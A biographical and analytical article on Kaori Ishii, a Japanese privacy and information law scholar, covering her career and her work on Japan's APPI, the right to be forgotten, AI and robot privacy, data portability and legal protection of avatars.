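# Kaori Ishii: Japanese scholar of privacy and information law

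## From legal practice to a doctorate in privacy law, 1997 to 2010

Kaori Ishii (石井夏生利) is a Japanese scholar of privacy and information law. She is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, and her entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, still lists her there in fiscal 2026. She is known for long studies comparing Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) with European and North American law, and she advises government bodies that supervise and revise the Act.

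### From the law office to graduate school

Ishii passed the second stage of the national bar examination in November 1996, according to the author note in her 2017 book, and received her law degree from Tokyo Metropolitan University four months later. From April 1997 to March 1999 she trained in the 51st term of the Legal Training and Research Institute, the Supreme Court's school for future judges, prosecutors and lawyers. She then practiced law and did corporate legal work until October 2004.

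She became a lawyer at 25. She left her law office for a private company's legal department because she felt that lawyers needed experience of society to be effective, according to *How Much (and How) Can We Protect Our Privacy?*, a profile the University of Tsukuba published when she later worked there. The company put her in charge of the APPI. In Chuo University's *プライバシー権の本質を探り、個人情報保護法制のあり方を明らかにする*, a bilingual account of her research, Ishii recalls that the internet was spreading fast and Japan was enacting a personal information law that would apply to private companies. The work made her want to study what was then a new field, and she entered Chuo's Graduate School of Law while still employed.

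Ishii finished her master's degree in March 2004. A Japanese master's course normally takes two years, so she probably began it around April 2002, while the bill was still before parliament. She gave up company work six months before the Act came fully into force in April 2005. She had therefore seen from the inside how a firm prepared for the rules, when nobody could yet say how strictly the authorities would apply them.

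The Institute of Information Security, a graduate university, hired her in November 2004 while she was a doctoral student. Chuo University's register of her posts and publications, *ISHII Kaori*, lists her as an assistant in the Hayashi laboratory until May 2007, then briefly as an assistant professor, as a lecturer from September 2007, and as an associate professor from April 2009 to March 2010. She received her doctorate from Chuo's programme in international business law in March 2007.

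Her supervisor at Chuo was Masao Horibe, who later chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the independent regulator that now supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal information. In *EUデータ保護法* (2020), Ishii thanks him for guiding her since her student days and for contributing a recommendation to each book she had written alone.

### What the APPI required of companies

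Fujii's study of how the Act came about, *個人情報保護法制定過程に関する考察*, begins with a memorandum that party policy chiefs agreed in June 1999. The government put a bill before parliament in March 2001, but it stalled amid a media campaign against it and lapsed in December 2002. A second attempt succeeded, and the government promulgated the Act on 30 May 2003. Before the Act took full effect, the Internet Association Japan produced a pamphlet for the government's small business agency, explaining that firms would soon have duties under it.

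Those duties depend on the category of information. "Personal information" is the widest category. It becomes "personal data" once a firm organises it in a searchable database, and "retained personal data" if the firm has the power to disclose or correct it. A firm must specify the purpose for which it uses personal information, and can generally handle it freely within that purpose. It usually needs the person's consent before passing personal data to a third party. Individuals can ask to see what a firm holds on them only if it is retained personal data and the statutory conditions are met.

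Enforcement of the Act was mild. A firm that broke the rules first received a recommendation from the supervising authority, then an order. Only a breach of the order was punishable, by at most six months in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. According to the University of Tsukuba profile, the authorities had never imposed a penalty under the Act about ten years after it took shape. The profile also discusses the 2014 leak at Benesse, where a temporary worker sold customer records to list brokers. Prosecutors charged the suspect under the Unfair Competition Prevention Law rather than the Act.

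That case shows why Ishii describes the APPI as a law that regulates businesses, and not one designed to protect personal information directly. The Act's text supports her description. In the 2021 commentary that Ishii, Sogabe and Mori edited, the chapter that binds private firms, Articles 15 to 58-5, is headed "duties of businesses handling personal information". The supervising editor of a later book on the Act also notes in its foreword, *監修のことば*, that the Act's statement of purpose does not mention privacy. The editor explains that the law divides authority over information among individuals, firms and public bodies, and mostly ignores how sensitive an item is or how much harm its use could do. As a result, a business can find the rules excessive even when a customer finds them too weak.

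The Japanese Constitution does not mention privacy by name, but Ishii finds the basis for protecting personal information as a privacy right in Article 13. The article opens with "All of the people shall be respected as individuals" and makes the right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the supreme consideration in legislation, so far as this does not interfere with the public welfare. The courts developed the practical standards case by case, in lawsuits over privacy infringement. Someone whose past is exposed by a magazine can sue the author and the publisher under those precedents, regardless of what the APPI provides.

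Oshima's *研究紹介*, an outline of research on the subject, notes that Parliament has since revised the Act heavily, in 2015, 2020 and 2021. The latest revision became law in July 2026. European law has steadily influenced these changes, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which replaced a 1995 directive in 2018.

### From being let alone to controlling one's information

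The doctoral research Ishii began in these years concerned the older history behind the Act. That history starts in the United States in 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. A lawyer's account of the article, *プライバシーの権利* (2004), describes it as a response to sensational newspapers, which had been printing details of the Warren family's private life. Warren and Brandeis wanted a legal right that people like them could use against the press.

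Miyashita's *プライバシー・個人情報保護の新世代* divides what followed into two generations, the first understanding privacy as a right to be let alone and the second as a right to control one's own information (自己情報コントロール権). Japanese lawyers use the latter term for a person's right to decide how others collect, use and share information about them.

A right to be let alone stops a newspaper from printing a patient's diagnosis, while control over one's own information also lets the patient make demands of the hospital. Shizawa, in *日本におけるプライバシー権と自己情報コントロール権の発展*, describes this control as an active claim to have whoever holds the information collect and manage it properly, and correct or erase it. The idea gained ground in Japan after the "After the Banquet" case, a privacy suit over a novel by Yukio Mishima. Ishii's earliest paper in Chuo University's register, published in January 2004, dealt with this kind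 of claim in the context of medical information and the right of access to it.

Control over one's information remains the prevailing account of privacy among Japanese constitutional scholars. Otonashi, in *プライバシー権の再構成*, traces this account to the constitutional scholar Koji Sato and argues that "control" has become vague as scholars have found more reasons to value privacy. Otonashi would replace it with a right to have one's information handled properly, which would not depend on the individual's own choice. Yamada (2026), approaching the question from private law in *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（4・完）*, also concludes that exclusive control does not suit personal data well.

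The text of the APPI never settled what the Act is for. It requires consent for some transfers and allows some requests for access, which suggests that it is meant to give people control over their information, but it also lets a firm use information without asking if the firm keeps to its stated purpose. The answer therefore has to come from outside the text, and Ishii looked for it in the history of privacy.

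### The 2007 thesis and the 2008 book

Her thesis title translates as "The Historical Development and Contemporary Issues of Privacy and Personal Information Protection Law". Keiso Shobo in Tokyo published the book that followed, *Principles and Contemporary Issues of the Personal Information Protection Law* (個人情報保護法の理念と現代的課題), in May 2008. Its subtitle refers to the history of the right to privacy and an international perspective.

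In her Chuo University profile, Ishii describes her doctoral work as a comparative study, centred on Europe and the United States, that traced the right to privacy from its historical development to the enactment of personal information law. A January 2005 article, whose title refers to the first advocacy of a right to privacy and its background, looks like an early part of the same project.

By starting with the history of privacy, Ishii treats the APPI as a descendant of the right to privacy, even though the legislature left the word "privacy" out of the Act's statement of purpose. The book's title also suggests this view, since 理念, translated here as "principles", is closer in meaning to "guiding ideal". On this reading, the duties the Act places on businesses are a means of protecting privacy, and one can ask how well they do so.

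Between the 1890 article and the 2003 Act, the focus of privacy law also shifted from complaints about newspapers to computers and trade. Shimpo describes the main steps in *図書館における個人情報・プライバシーの保護*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted eight principles for personal data in 1980, and the Council of Europe followed in 1981 with a convention on automated processing. Japan passed a law in 1988 on computer-processed data held by government agencies, and the European directive came in the 1990s. When Japan legislated for private companies, it joined an international system that others had largely designed. A comparative history was therefore a practical way to learn the original purpose of the new Act's provisions.

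Ishii's summary describes how she conducted the research but leaves out its recommendations, so it is harder to establish what she concluded for Japan from the comparison. The University of Tsukuba's report of her views some years later gives an indication. In that account, Americans distrust government intervention and rely on voluntary restraint, expecting the market to drive out a firm that misuses data. Europeans build idealistic systems that they then struggle to apply strictly. Japan, with its "strong village-like social structure", had no objective concept of privacy until it imported one from the West, and the concept still fits poorly with legislation. She therefore saw a need for a neutral third-party body to carry out enforcement.

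The profile offers no evidence for the sweeping claim about Japanese society. The narrower point, that the legal doctrine came from abroad, is well supported. Shizawa also says it arrived largely after the Second World War, under American influence. The case for an independent regulator does not really depend on the cultural claim, because a law that works through recommendations and orders needs somebody to issue them, and in 2005 Japan had no single body with that job.

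In his foreword to her 2020 book, Horibe cited her 2008 and 2017 books as examples of her many substantial works on personal information law. He counted four sole-authored volumes of several hundred pages each in the roughly twelve years after her doctorate. Horibe was praising a student he had supervised, though he was also writing as the PPC's former chair.

### Early papers and a first prize

Ishii's shorter papers from these years are closely related to the work of her employer, an institute for information security. In 2008 she published one article on the liability of information security auditors and another on the responsibility of security specialists. In both, she considers what experts in this young profession owe to people who relied on their checks when a system fails. This question concerns professional duty more than privacy. It resembles the problem she had met as a company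 lawyer, where the law requires an organisation to be careful and someone has to work out what that involves.

Two of her 2010 papers analysed foreign court cases. One, published in January, examined *ACLU v. NSA*, an American challenge to warrantless wiretapping, as a trade-off between security and privacy. The other, published in July, used *S and Marper v. United Kingdom* to discuss databases of biological information. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in that case that Britain violated the right to private life by indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Such judgments suit the comparative method well because the court must state openly both the benefit to the state of holding the data and the loss to the individual.

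The government also used such comparisons. Ishii wrote part of a March 2009 report on how other countries protect personal information, and part of another report a year later on the safeguards companies apply when they send data abroad. Horibe worked on both reports.

In March 2010, the last month of her post at the institute, the Telecommunications Advancement Foundation gave her the encouragement prize of its Telecom Social Science Award. Chuo University's register does not link the prize to a particular work. In April 2010 she moved to the University of Tsukuba as an associate professor.

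## Research at the University of Tsukuba, 2010 to 2019

Ishii was an associate professor of library, information and media studies at Tsukuba from April 2010 to March 2019. Chuo University's register also lists a sabbatical from April 2016 to March 2017, which she spent as a visiting professor at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University) in Toronto.

In *Recent Discussions on the "Right to be Forgotten"* (2021), Ishii observed that topics in information law go in and out of fashion. Her examples from the previous ten years were lifelogs, big data, cloud computing, artificial intelligence and digital platforms. Her Tsukuba publications cover many of the same topics. Most of them return to a difficulty in the theory she had studied for her doctorate: it is hard for people to control their own information when machines collect data that nobody consciously provides.

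### Lifelogs and big data

A lifelog is the record a person leaves through activity such as searches, purchases and phone signals. Ishii published her first article on lifelogs in June 2010, and her KAKEN entry lists a grant for comparative research on them from fiscal 2011 to 2013. In 2011 she also received an encouragement prize in social science for her work in these years from the Mobile Communication Fund, NTT Docomo's foundation.

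Ishii made her argument most compactly in a September 2012 paper for an engineering society, on big data services and privacy law abroad. Under the control theory, a person makes active claims, such as asking to see or correct a record. Ishii thought the newest proposals were more defensive. The European Commission had proposed a "right to be forgotten" that January, and American regulators were discussing "Do Not Track", a browser signal asking websites not to follow the user. In both cases the person mainly wants the collector to stop. Japanese accounts of control already included a claim to erasure, however, which weakens the contrast. Ishii also expected strong enforcement behind both ideas, but she was right only about Europe. Do Not Track never became a binding federal rule in the United States, and most websites ignored the signal.

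Ishii also doubted that privacy theory could protect data that does not necessarily identify anyone, a point that has lasted better than the paper's other one. A record of a phone's movements may carry no name, yet an advertiser can still use it to single out the owner. If the data identifies nobody, it is unclear whose right the advertiser has infringed. She also asked what kind of "permission" makes the use of lifelog data lawful. In another 2012 paper, she examined property rights as a basis for privacy. She also studied identifiability and consent in targeted advertising, in a project that the KDDI Foundation funded until 2015.

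Japanese law has since partly addressed this doubt. *NII Today*, the magazine of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, warned in September 2021 that data that is not personal at first can become personal when a recipient matches it with other records. Under the 2020 revision of the APPI, a firm that expects a recipient to link browsing histories or similar data to an identifiable individual must check that the person has consented before passing the data on. Data that nobody links in this way still falls largely outside the Act.

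### The Benesse leak and the limits of the APPI

In the University of Tsukuba's 2014 profile, Ishii commented on the leak of customer records from the education company Benesse. Ishii said the temporary worker who stole and sold the records had not committed an offence under the APPI, because the worker was not a business handling personal information. Ishii also said a business did not break the Act merely because its data was stolen, provided it had acquired and managed the data properly.

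Prosecutors instead used the Unfair Competition Prevention Law, which protects trade secrets. A confidential customer list counts as a trade secret because it has commercial value to the company. Under this charge, the theft was a wrong against Benesse, although the families described in the records had their own reasons to want that information kept private.

The University of Tsukuba described the stolen information as properly protected and managed, but in September 2014 the economy ministry issued Benesse a recommendation under the APPI for failings in security and in its supervision of contractors. The Act had no penalty for the person who took the data.

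Parliament closed that gap in 2015 by revising the Act to make it a crime to supply or steal a personal information database for improper gain, punishable by up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The revised Act also required firms to keep records when they pass personal data to others, so that investigators could trace a list from broker to broker. Ishii studied illegal data collection and data breaches under a grant that ran from fiscal 2015 to 2018, and compared breaches in Japan, the United States and Britain in a 2016 paper with Taro Komukai.

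The 2020 revision went further and obliged firms to report serious leaks. According to a February 2024 seminar report from JIPDEC, a foundation that certifies companies' privacy practices, this at first covered only data already organised in a firm's database. It did not cover "web skimming", in which attackers tamper with a shopping site and copy what customers type. The PPC extended the reporting rules to such cases from April 2024.

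In the Tsukuba profile, Ishii said that revising laws could not fundamentally resolve the conflict between big data and the protection of personal information, and that individuals needed better information literacy. She also discussed anonymous users who expose someone's past on an online forum. The victim cannot easily sue them, so the question becomes whether the service hosting the material is liable.

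### The right to be forgotten

A European court had just ruled on a similar question about search engines. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. He had long settled the matter, but in 2010 a Google search for his name still led to the notices. Spain's data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper but upheld the one against Google.

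The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favour on 13 May 2014. It reasoned that a search engine is a "controller" with its own duties under data protection law, because it decides why and how it processes the personal data on the pages it indexes. A search by name also gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The person can therefore ask the engine to remove a link even if the original page is lawful and stays online. The court held that this right normally outweighs both the engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but that the balance can change if, for example, the person has a role in public life.

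Ishii thought "forgotten" was the wrong word because the judgment only made information easier to forget, as she wrote in slides for a communications ministry working group in April 2015. She said it favoured the person making the claim, and observed that search engines were turning from unedited into edited media. Google's early decisions, which she listed, are examples of this editing. The company removed links to a decades-old article about the murder of an Italian applicant's husband. When a British doctor asked it to remove more than 50 links to newspaper stories about botched procedures, it removed only three, which led to pages that gave the doctor's personal details without mentioning the procedures.

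In *The meanings of the "right to be forgotten" and surrounding discussions* (2015), Ishii argued that the right extends an older kind of privacy claim. Revealing a person's history without consent is a traditional form of privacy infringement, and the Japanese Supreme Court had recognised an interest in rehabilitation without hindrance in 1994. She predicted that the European ruling would have little influence on Japanese courts. She thought it was more valuable for the practical questions it forced search engines to answer, such as what criteria to use for removal and whether to notify the website concerned.

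A Japanese test case was already under way. Police had arrested a man in November 2011 for buying sex from a child, and a court had fined him 500,000 yen. More than three years later, a Google search for his name and home prefecture still returned 49 results about the arrest. The Saitama District Court ordered Google to remove them and upheld its order in December 2015, stating that even a convicted person should have a right to be forgotten after some time, depending on the crime. According to Nakajima's *検索結果の削除と忘れられる権利* (2019), the press reported this as the first Japanese ruling to recognise the right, which led people to expect that the Supreme Court might rule on it too.

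The Tokyo High Court reversed the order in July 2016. It found no explicit basis for a right to be forgotten in Japanese law and treated the case as an ordinary reputation and privacy claim. On 31 January 2017 the Supreme Court agreed with the result, without using the phrase "right to be forgotten". It told courts to weigh factors such as the nature of the fact, the harm to the person, their social position and how circumstances have changed since publication. A search company must remove a result only if the interest in keeping the fact private clearly prevails. The man had a family and a job and had apparently not reoffended, but the court considered child prostitution still a matter of public interest.

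Ishii's prediction was right about the Supreme Court, although one lower court had adopted the European language within months. Her reading of the right as an old privacy claim also fits the decision, but it did not help the applicant, because treating the claim as traditional privacy allowed the court to apply a domestic balancing test and set a high threshold. She wrote an English note on the decision in 2017, a longer case comment in February 2018 and an entry for a casebook on media law that December.

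By 2021 she was openly critical of the rulings that followed. Her article that year lists failed claims by a university teacher fined for drink-driving and by someone convicted 12 years earlier of collecting money for telephone fraudsters. She attributed the difference from Europe to two features of the Japanese decision. Under it, search results are partly the company's own expression, and the applicant must show that privacy clearly prevails. European law initially favours the applicant, and the GDPR requires the company to prove compelling grounds. She warned that if the Japanese trend became entrenched, the interest in rehabilitation could come to exist in name only. She asked courts to consider that a criminal record grows more sensitive with time, and to draw on the reasons limitation periods expire and sentences lose their legal effect.

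The 2020 revision of the APPI gave people more power to make firms erase their data or stop using it, but Ishii pointed out that the revision offered little help with search engines. Search engines do not normally index their data as personal information, so under the accepted interpretation the Act's duties do not apply to them.

The law on social media has since diverged from the law on search results. One case in her article concerned a man arrested for entering a women's changing room. He had won an order against Twitter at first instance but lost on appeal. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, without requiring his interest to prevail "clearly". The stricter 2017 test still applies to search results. Ishii also contributed a 21-page commentary to the March 2021 Japanese edition of *Ctrl+Z*, Meg Leta Jones's book on the right to be forgotten.

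### The Present and Future of the Personal Information Protection Law

Ishii's main book of the Tsukuba years appeared in July 2014, the month the Benesse leak became public. The 2015 revision of the APPI soon made it out of date. Shimpo, in *改正個人情報保護法の論点* (2016), explains the revision as a response to ten years of rapid change in information technology. Ishii published a 528-page new edition, *The Present and Future of Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, in April 2017, a month before the revised Act took full effect. Its subtitle pairs world trends with Japan's future, in keeping with the comparative method of her 2008 book.

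Her papers from around the time of the two editions covered privacy law in the EU, the United States and Canada. In 2012 she compared the EU's draft regulation with the Obama administration's proposed consumer privacy bill of rights. In 2016 she examined the European concept of personal data and how far anonymisation removes information from its scope. After her year in Toronto, she published *Laws on Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Canada* (2017), which describes Canada as having built its own system while taking account of European and American efforts. Canada's private-sector law adopted a code that a national standards body had approved in 1996, and the EU's restrictions on sending data abroad gave the country a further reason to legislate.

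In her work on Japan in this period, Ishii put much weight on institutions. A 2013 law on national identity numbers had created the country's first independent data protection authority, the Specific Personal Information Protection Commission. In the Tsukuba profile, she described a system in which interested parties would work out ways to make data less identifiable, and therefore easier to use, and then seek the commission's authorisation. The 2015 revision moved in that direction by turning the commission into the PPC and creating a category of anonymously processed information that firms may share without consent under set conditions.

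The legal structure covered in the 2017 edition has changed again. At that time, one act governed businesses and two others governed national government bodies and independent administrative agencies. Parliament merged the three acts in 2021 and put both the public and private sectors under the PPC. Nakata (2022) cautions that the merger is incomplete because the single statute keeps most of the differences between public and private duties.

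### Robots equipped with artificial intelligence

Her time in Toronto also shaped her best-known English paper, *Comparative legal study on privacy and personal data protection for robots*, which *AI and Society* published online in August 2017 and in print in 2019. Ryerson housed an institute that promoted Privacy by Design, the approach Ann Cavoukian had developed as Ontario's privacy commissioner. Engineers who follow it build privacy into a system from the start and make it the default setting, so that users do not have to protect themselves. Ishii made this approach the paper's main recommendation.

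Ishii approached robots through their functions, with examples including self-driving cars and delivery drones. She also drew on a 2016 Japanese government report about networks of AI systems. The report's proposed controls covered robots that enter private spaces, watch people there or let outsiders gain access, as well as the analysis of biological information, including brain data. Such machines can profile people and make discriminatory decisions about them for reasons nobody can see. They also make consent difficult, because people can hardly agree in advance to uses the system has yet to learn. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned that people would mostly be unable to understand the models machine learning produces.

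She compared four jurisdictions and concluded that each had only partly addressed these problems. The EU had the broadest rules, which banned processing sensitive data unless an exception applied. American constitutional law protected people against searches by the state, including a thermal scan of a house and a tracking device on a car. The United States regulated companies more through particular statutes and the Federal Trade Commission. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the commission's charges that it had unlawfully marketed profiles to employers. Canada had separate laws for federal institutions and businesses. Japan had just revised the APPI, and committees in both houses of parliament had attached resolutions on the importance of Privacy by Design.

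Ishii preferred Privacy by Design because it is flexible and works as soft law. She expected it to protect people without effort on their part while leaving room for AI to develop. She also wanted technology that adapts to a person's changing choices in different contexts. She wanted more research on explaining opaque algorithms and on differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any individual. If AI surpassed human intelligence, she saw a "kill switch" as the last resort for preserving individual choice.

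The paper's weak point is its reliance on soft law. A company that profits from profiling has little reason to limit it through design unless a regulator can intervene. Design also works best for risks that engineers can foresee, but much of the paper concerns systems whose behaviour is hard to foresee. A kill switch that stops a robot cannot recover information the robot has already sent elsewhere.

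Europe has since relied more on binding law. The GDPR made data protection by design a legal duty from May 2018, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Other jurisdictions in her comparison did not follow. At a JIPDEC seminar in March 2025, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai noted that Canada's comparable bill had lapsed that January and that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI. Ochiai expected voluntary measures by companies to remain the main approach in the United States, which is closer to the soft approach Ishii preferred in 2017.

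### Profiling and data portability

Ishii wrote a chapter on the impact of networked AI on traditional privacy theory for a November 2017 book on AI law and policy. Profiling, the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits or behaviour, is a clear example of this impact. Older doctrine concerns facts that someone reveals, but profiling can produce a new claim about a person, such as a likely illness, from records that seem harmless individually.

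She published two articles on the regulation of profiling, one in the law journal *Jurist* in June 2018 and one in the bar federation's magazine in June 2019. The GDPR, which had just begun to apply, lets people object to certain kinds of profiling and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that refuses a loan this way must generally rely on one of a few exceptions and offer human review. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

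The APPI had no equivalent rule when Ishii wrote. The 2020 revision did not add one, but it prohibited firms from using personal information in ways likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts. It also let people demand that a firm stop using their data if the handling threatens their rights or legitimate interests. In 2021 Ishii noted that this condition leaves much room for interpretation. It could cover some harmful profiling, though the person has to discover the profile before making a demand.

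Her 2018 conference paper *Discussions on the Right to Data Portability from Legal Perspectives* deals with another new European right. The GDPR lets people obtain the data they have provided to a service in a machine-readable form and take it to a competitor. The right covers observed data, such as a user's activity history, but not what the service infers from it. According to critics Ishii discusses, a seller leaving eBay could therefore take personal details but not the reputation built there, which may matter more to the seller's business.

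Ishii called the right to data portability promising but thought the existing provision ineffective. She accepted that data protection law could let individuals collect their own data, but did not think it should force one company to transfer data directly to another. That would restrict the company's economic freedom for the sake of competition, which is not the purpose of data protection. If lawmakers wanted such transfers, she preferred that they use competition law, with duties that depended on the type of platform and did not burden large and small firms equally. She acknowledged that American and European courts make a dominant company deal with its rivals only in exceptional cases, and that compulsory sharing might discourage innovation.

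The EU later adopted something close to her distinction. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to provide continuous, real-time portability, in addition to the general right in the GDPR. But Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Portability Revisited* that legal conceptions of portability still favour service providers over users. *What if you move on from your AI companion?* says people are unlikely at present to be able to change AI companions and keep their personalised history. Japan has not created a general portability right, although the 2020 revision of the APPI lets people request their retained personal data in electronic form.

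## Research at Chuo University since 2019

Ishii returned to Chuo University, where she had earned her doctorate, as a professor in April 2019. She joined the Faculty of Global Informatics, which opened that month and combines law with information technology. According to her Chuo research profile, she has been deputy director of the university's ELSI Center, named for the ethical, legal and social implications of new technology, since April 2021. The university's register lists her as dean of the faculty from November 2025.

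### Reference works and an article on consent

In September 2019, little more than a year after the GDPR began to apply, Ishii and Taro Komukai published *Overview of the GDPR* (概説GDPR), an introduction for general readers. Many Japanese companies needed such an introduction because the regulation also binds firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Ishii was the sole author of *EU Data Protection Law* (EUデータ保護法), a 382-page scholarly work published in January 2020.

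Her largest project is a commentary on the APPI, which she edits with the constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe and the lawyer Ryoji Mori. Lawyers use a commentary to look up what the terms in an article of an act mean and where opinions differ. The 1,144-page first edition appeared in March 2021, two months before the 2021 merger renumbered many of the Act's articles. The first volume of the second edition, published in February 2025, is longer than the whole first edition. The July 2026 revision of the Act will make parts of that volume outdated.

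In March 2020 KDDI's research institute gave Ishii its Nextcom paper award for an article on the concept of "consent" in EU data protection law. Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely and for a specific purpose, know what they are agreeing to, and show their agreement through a clear action. They may withdraw it at any time. A separate EU directive applies the same standard to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. The Court of Justice held in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The APPI also requires consent for certain acts but does not define it, leaving that to the PPC's guidelines. A Japanese firm with valid consent under the APPI may therefore still lack it under the GDPR.

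Kurita reports in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that critics of strict consent rules fear frequent, detailed requests turn consent into a formality, which defeats its purpose of supporting individual autonomy. Otonashi's alternative theory of privacy, which focuses on whether an organisation handles information properly, would rely less on consent.

### The person behind an avatar

Ishii's work on avatars is part of the government's Moonshot research programme, one of whose goals is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. The programme's "cybernetic avatars" include figures in virtual worlds and robots that stand in for an absent person. According to her March 2022 slides on avatar privacy, her task was to study which activities operators should be able to carry out anonymously and to whom they should reveal information about themselves.

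Ishii (2022), in *AIとプライバシー*, relayed a journalist's seven reasons why Second Life, an early virtual world, was unpopular in Japan, including its difficult controls and constant advertising. Her argument carries most weight if people come to spend much of their lives in virtual worlds, which remains uncertain. But Japanese courts already hear cases about VTubers, performers who stream video through an animated character, so the legal questions do not depend entirely on that happening.

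In *Legal issues on Identity Thefts of Avatars*, Ishii (2022) starts from the idea that avatars free people from their own appearance. She cites the American law professors Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh, who observe that orchestras hired many more women once selectors no longer knew the players' sex or race, and that avatars could also reduce bias in job interviews. Ishii argues that people shape the image they present to others by choosing an appearance, and that the law should protect this choice as a personality interest.

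The theory of control over one's own information mainly concerns who learns which facts. Ishii therefore also draws on the constitutional scholar Toshiyuki Munesue, who defines privacy as the freedom to present different images of oneself in different relationships. Privacy lets a person be strict at work and silly among friends by keeping the two audiences apart. Sogabe, her co-editor, has proposed a separate right against false portrayal, which would help someone whose interview a newspaper misreports. For avatars, Munesue's theory supports the user's choice of image, and Sogabe's proposal supports stopping others from distorting it.

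Suppose a schoolteacher runs an evening conversation club in a virtual world as a cartoon fox called Kon, and is much livelier as Kon than at school. On Ishii's analysis, Kon still expresses the teacher's personality, because the livelier manner is one side of her. The same would be true if she used a second avatar elsewhere. Nakazaki adds in *本人（中の人）とアバターの関係性* (2023) that some users see an avatar as an extension of themselves and others see it as a separate being. Ishii's test depends less on how users see the avatar than on whether it expresses any part of them.

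A Tokyo District Court decision of April 2021 on online criticism of a VTuber supports her. The court treated the character as a reflection of the performer's personality. The performer alone used the character, spoke in their own voice, controlled its movements through motion capture and talked about real events in their life. In March and August 2022, courts accepted that abuse of an avatar could defame the person behind it and ordered disclosure of information about the posters.

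If three teachers took turns as Kon, outsiders could not tell whose personality they were seeing. Ishii thinks misuse of the fox would be less likely to infringe anyone's identity in that case. The lawyer Takayuki Matsuo, whom she cites, worries that denying protection to shared characters would leave people free to abuse them. Matsuo suggests recognising an infringement against everyone involved if no other theory works. In *仮名・匿名で活動する主体に関する名誉権等の人格権法上の保護* (2024), Matsuo returned to the protection of people who act under pseudonyms. Ishii's and Matsuo's positions are partly compatible, since a defamation claim could still succeed where the claim over identity is weak.

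### Portrait and name rights

Japan's Supreme Court has recognised since 1969 that people have a freedom not to be photographed without consent or good reason. If the teacher's avatar were a realistic copy of her face, this portrait right would be a natural basis for a claim, but it is harder to apply to her fox avatar. Shinichiro Harada surveys the possible rights in *アバターに関する著作権と人格権* (2022). He argues that a portrait is whatever identifies a person, and compares a VTuber's character to a masked wrestler's costume. Harada would let users stop others from appearing as their avatar and keep using it themselves even if the copyright holder objects.

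Ishii examines this argument in *自己イメージの形成とアイデンティティ権* (2023). She accepts that a distinctive avatar can be closely tied to its user, but doubts that the portrait right should extend to avatars. The right has always protected the living body, which is unique to a person and constantly exposed to view. Harada also concedes that the interpretation is something of a leap, so for now the teacher could not count on a portrait right in the fox avatar.

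The right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a famous name or face, would help her little more. In a 2004 case about racehorses, the Supreme Court refused to recognise a similar right in things, and in 2012 it derived the right of publicity from personality. Ishii concludes that it would be difficult to give this right to a non-human avatar.

The name "Kon" offers a better basis. The Supreme Court described a person's name as a symbol of their personality in 1988. A Tokyo court accepted that a name can acquire this status through continued use in a 1993 case about a university teacher who wanted to keep using another name at work after marriage. Because most avatars go by pseudonyms, Ishii wants the protection against misuse of a name to cover pseudonyms too.

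### Impersonation and a right to identity

Suppose a stranger copies the fox and its name and joins the club. If the stranger insults the members while posing as Kon, they may think less of the teacher, and she can sue for defamation. If the stranger asks them for money, the criminal law on fraud applies. The law has a gap when the stranger merely behaves foolishly. This reveals no secret and may not damage the teacher's reputation, but it gives the members a false picture of her.

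A right to identity would make impersonation itself a legal wrong. The lawyer Yuichi Nakazawa, who represented the plaintiff in the first case to discuss the right, argues that it would let victims identify and stop an impersonator before further harm occurs. In February 2016 the Osaka District Court accepted that a claim might arise if others mistook the false persona's conduct for the victim's and the distress made ordinary life difficult. But it refused to order disclosure of the poster's details, and urged caution because there was no shared understanding of how much impersonation people must tolerate. In August 2017 an Osaka court again accepted that the law might protect a person's interest in their identity, but awarded damages only for injury to honour and the portrait right. By the 2016 standard, the teacher would probably lose a claim over one evening's prank, but she would have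 a better case if people had mistaken the false Kon for her for months.

Critics cited by Ishii warn that a loosely defined right could cover any first-person writing online modelled on a real person. They would keep the focus on names, portraits, honour and privacy. Ishii agrees that the right is immature. She would first use it as a reason for platforms to restrict impersonation through their terms of service and technical controls, and leave legislation until society agrees it is necessary. A platform can remove the false Kon quickly without resolving the legal theory, but the teacher then depends on the company's willingness to act and receives no compensation.

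Ishii's 2022 article also considers less typical cases, using a classification by Lemley and Volokh. A club member might set a headset to show the teacher, Kon, in a humiliating form that nobody else can see. Ishii calls this an infringement because it can change how the member treats Kon, but she is reluctant to impose a legal duty to prevent it, because that would protect one person's identity by intruding on another's private space. She discusses *Stanley v. Georgia*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state could not punish a man merely for keeping obscene films at home.

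Sharing the altered image is more serious. In 2006 the Tokyo District Court convicted a website operator of defamation for posting faked nude pictures of celebrities. The court accepted that viewers who knew the genre were unlikely to believe the pictures, but the offence requires only a risk to reputation. Sogabe thinks the case was really about false portrayal. Ishii thinks false portrayal also fits some deepfakes better than defamation does, and wants courts to define more precisely what counts as a loss of reputation.

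A label such as "fake Kon" would usually remove the legal problem, but Lemley and Volokh suggest that an immersive experience can leave an impression that the label does not correct. In their example, a fake Volokh makes silly remarks, and people take the real professor less seriously as a result. Ishii sees this as another reason to discuss identity rights if existing doctrines cannot deal with the harm.

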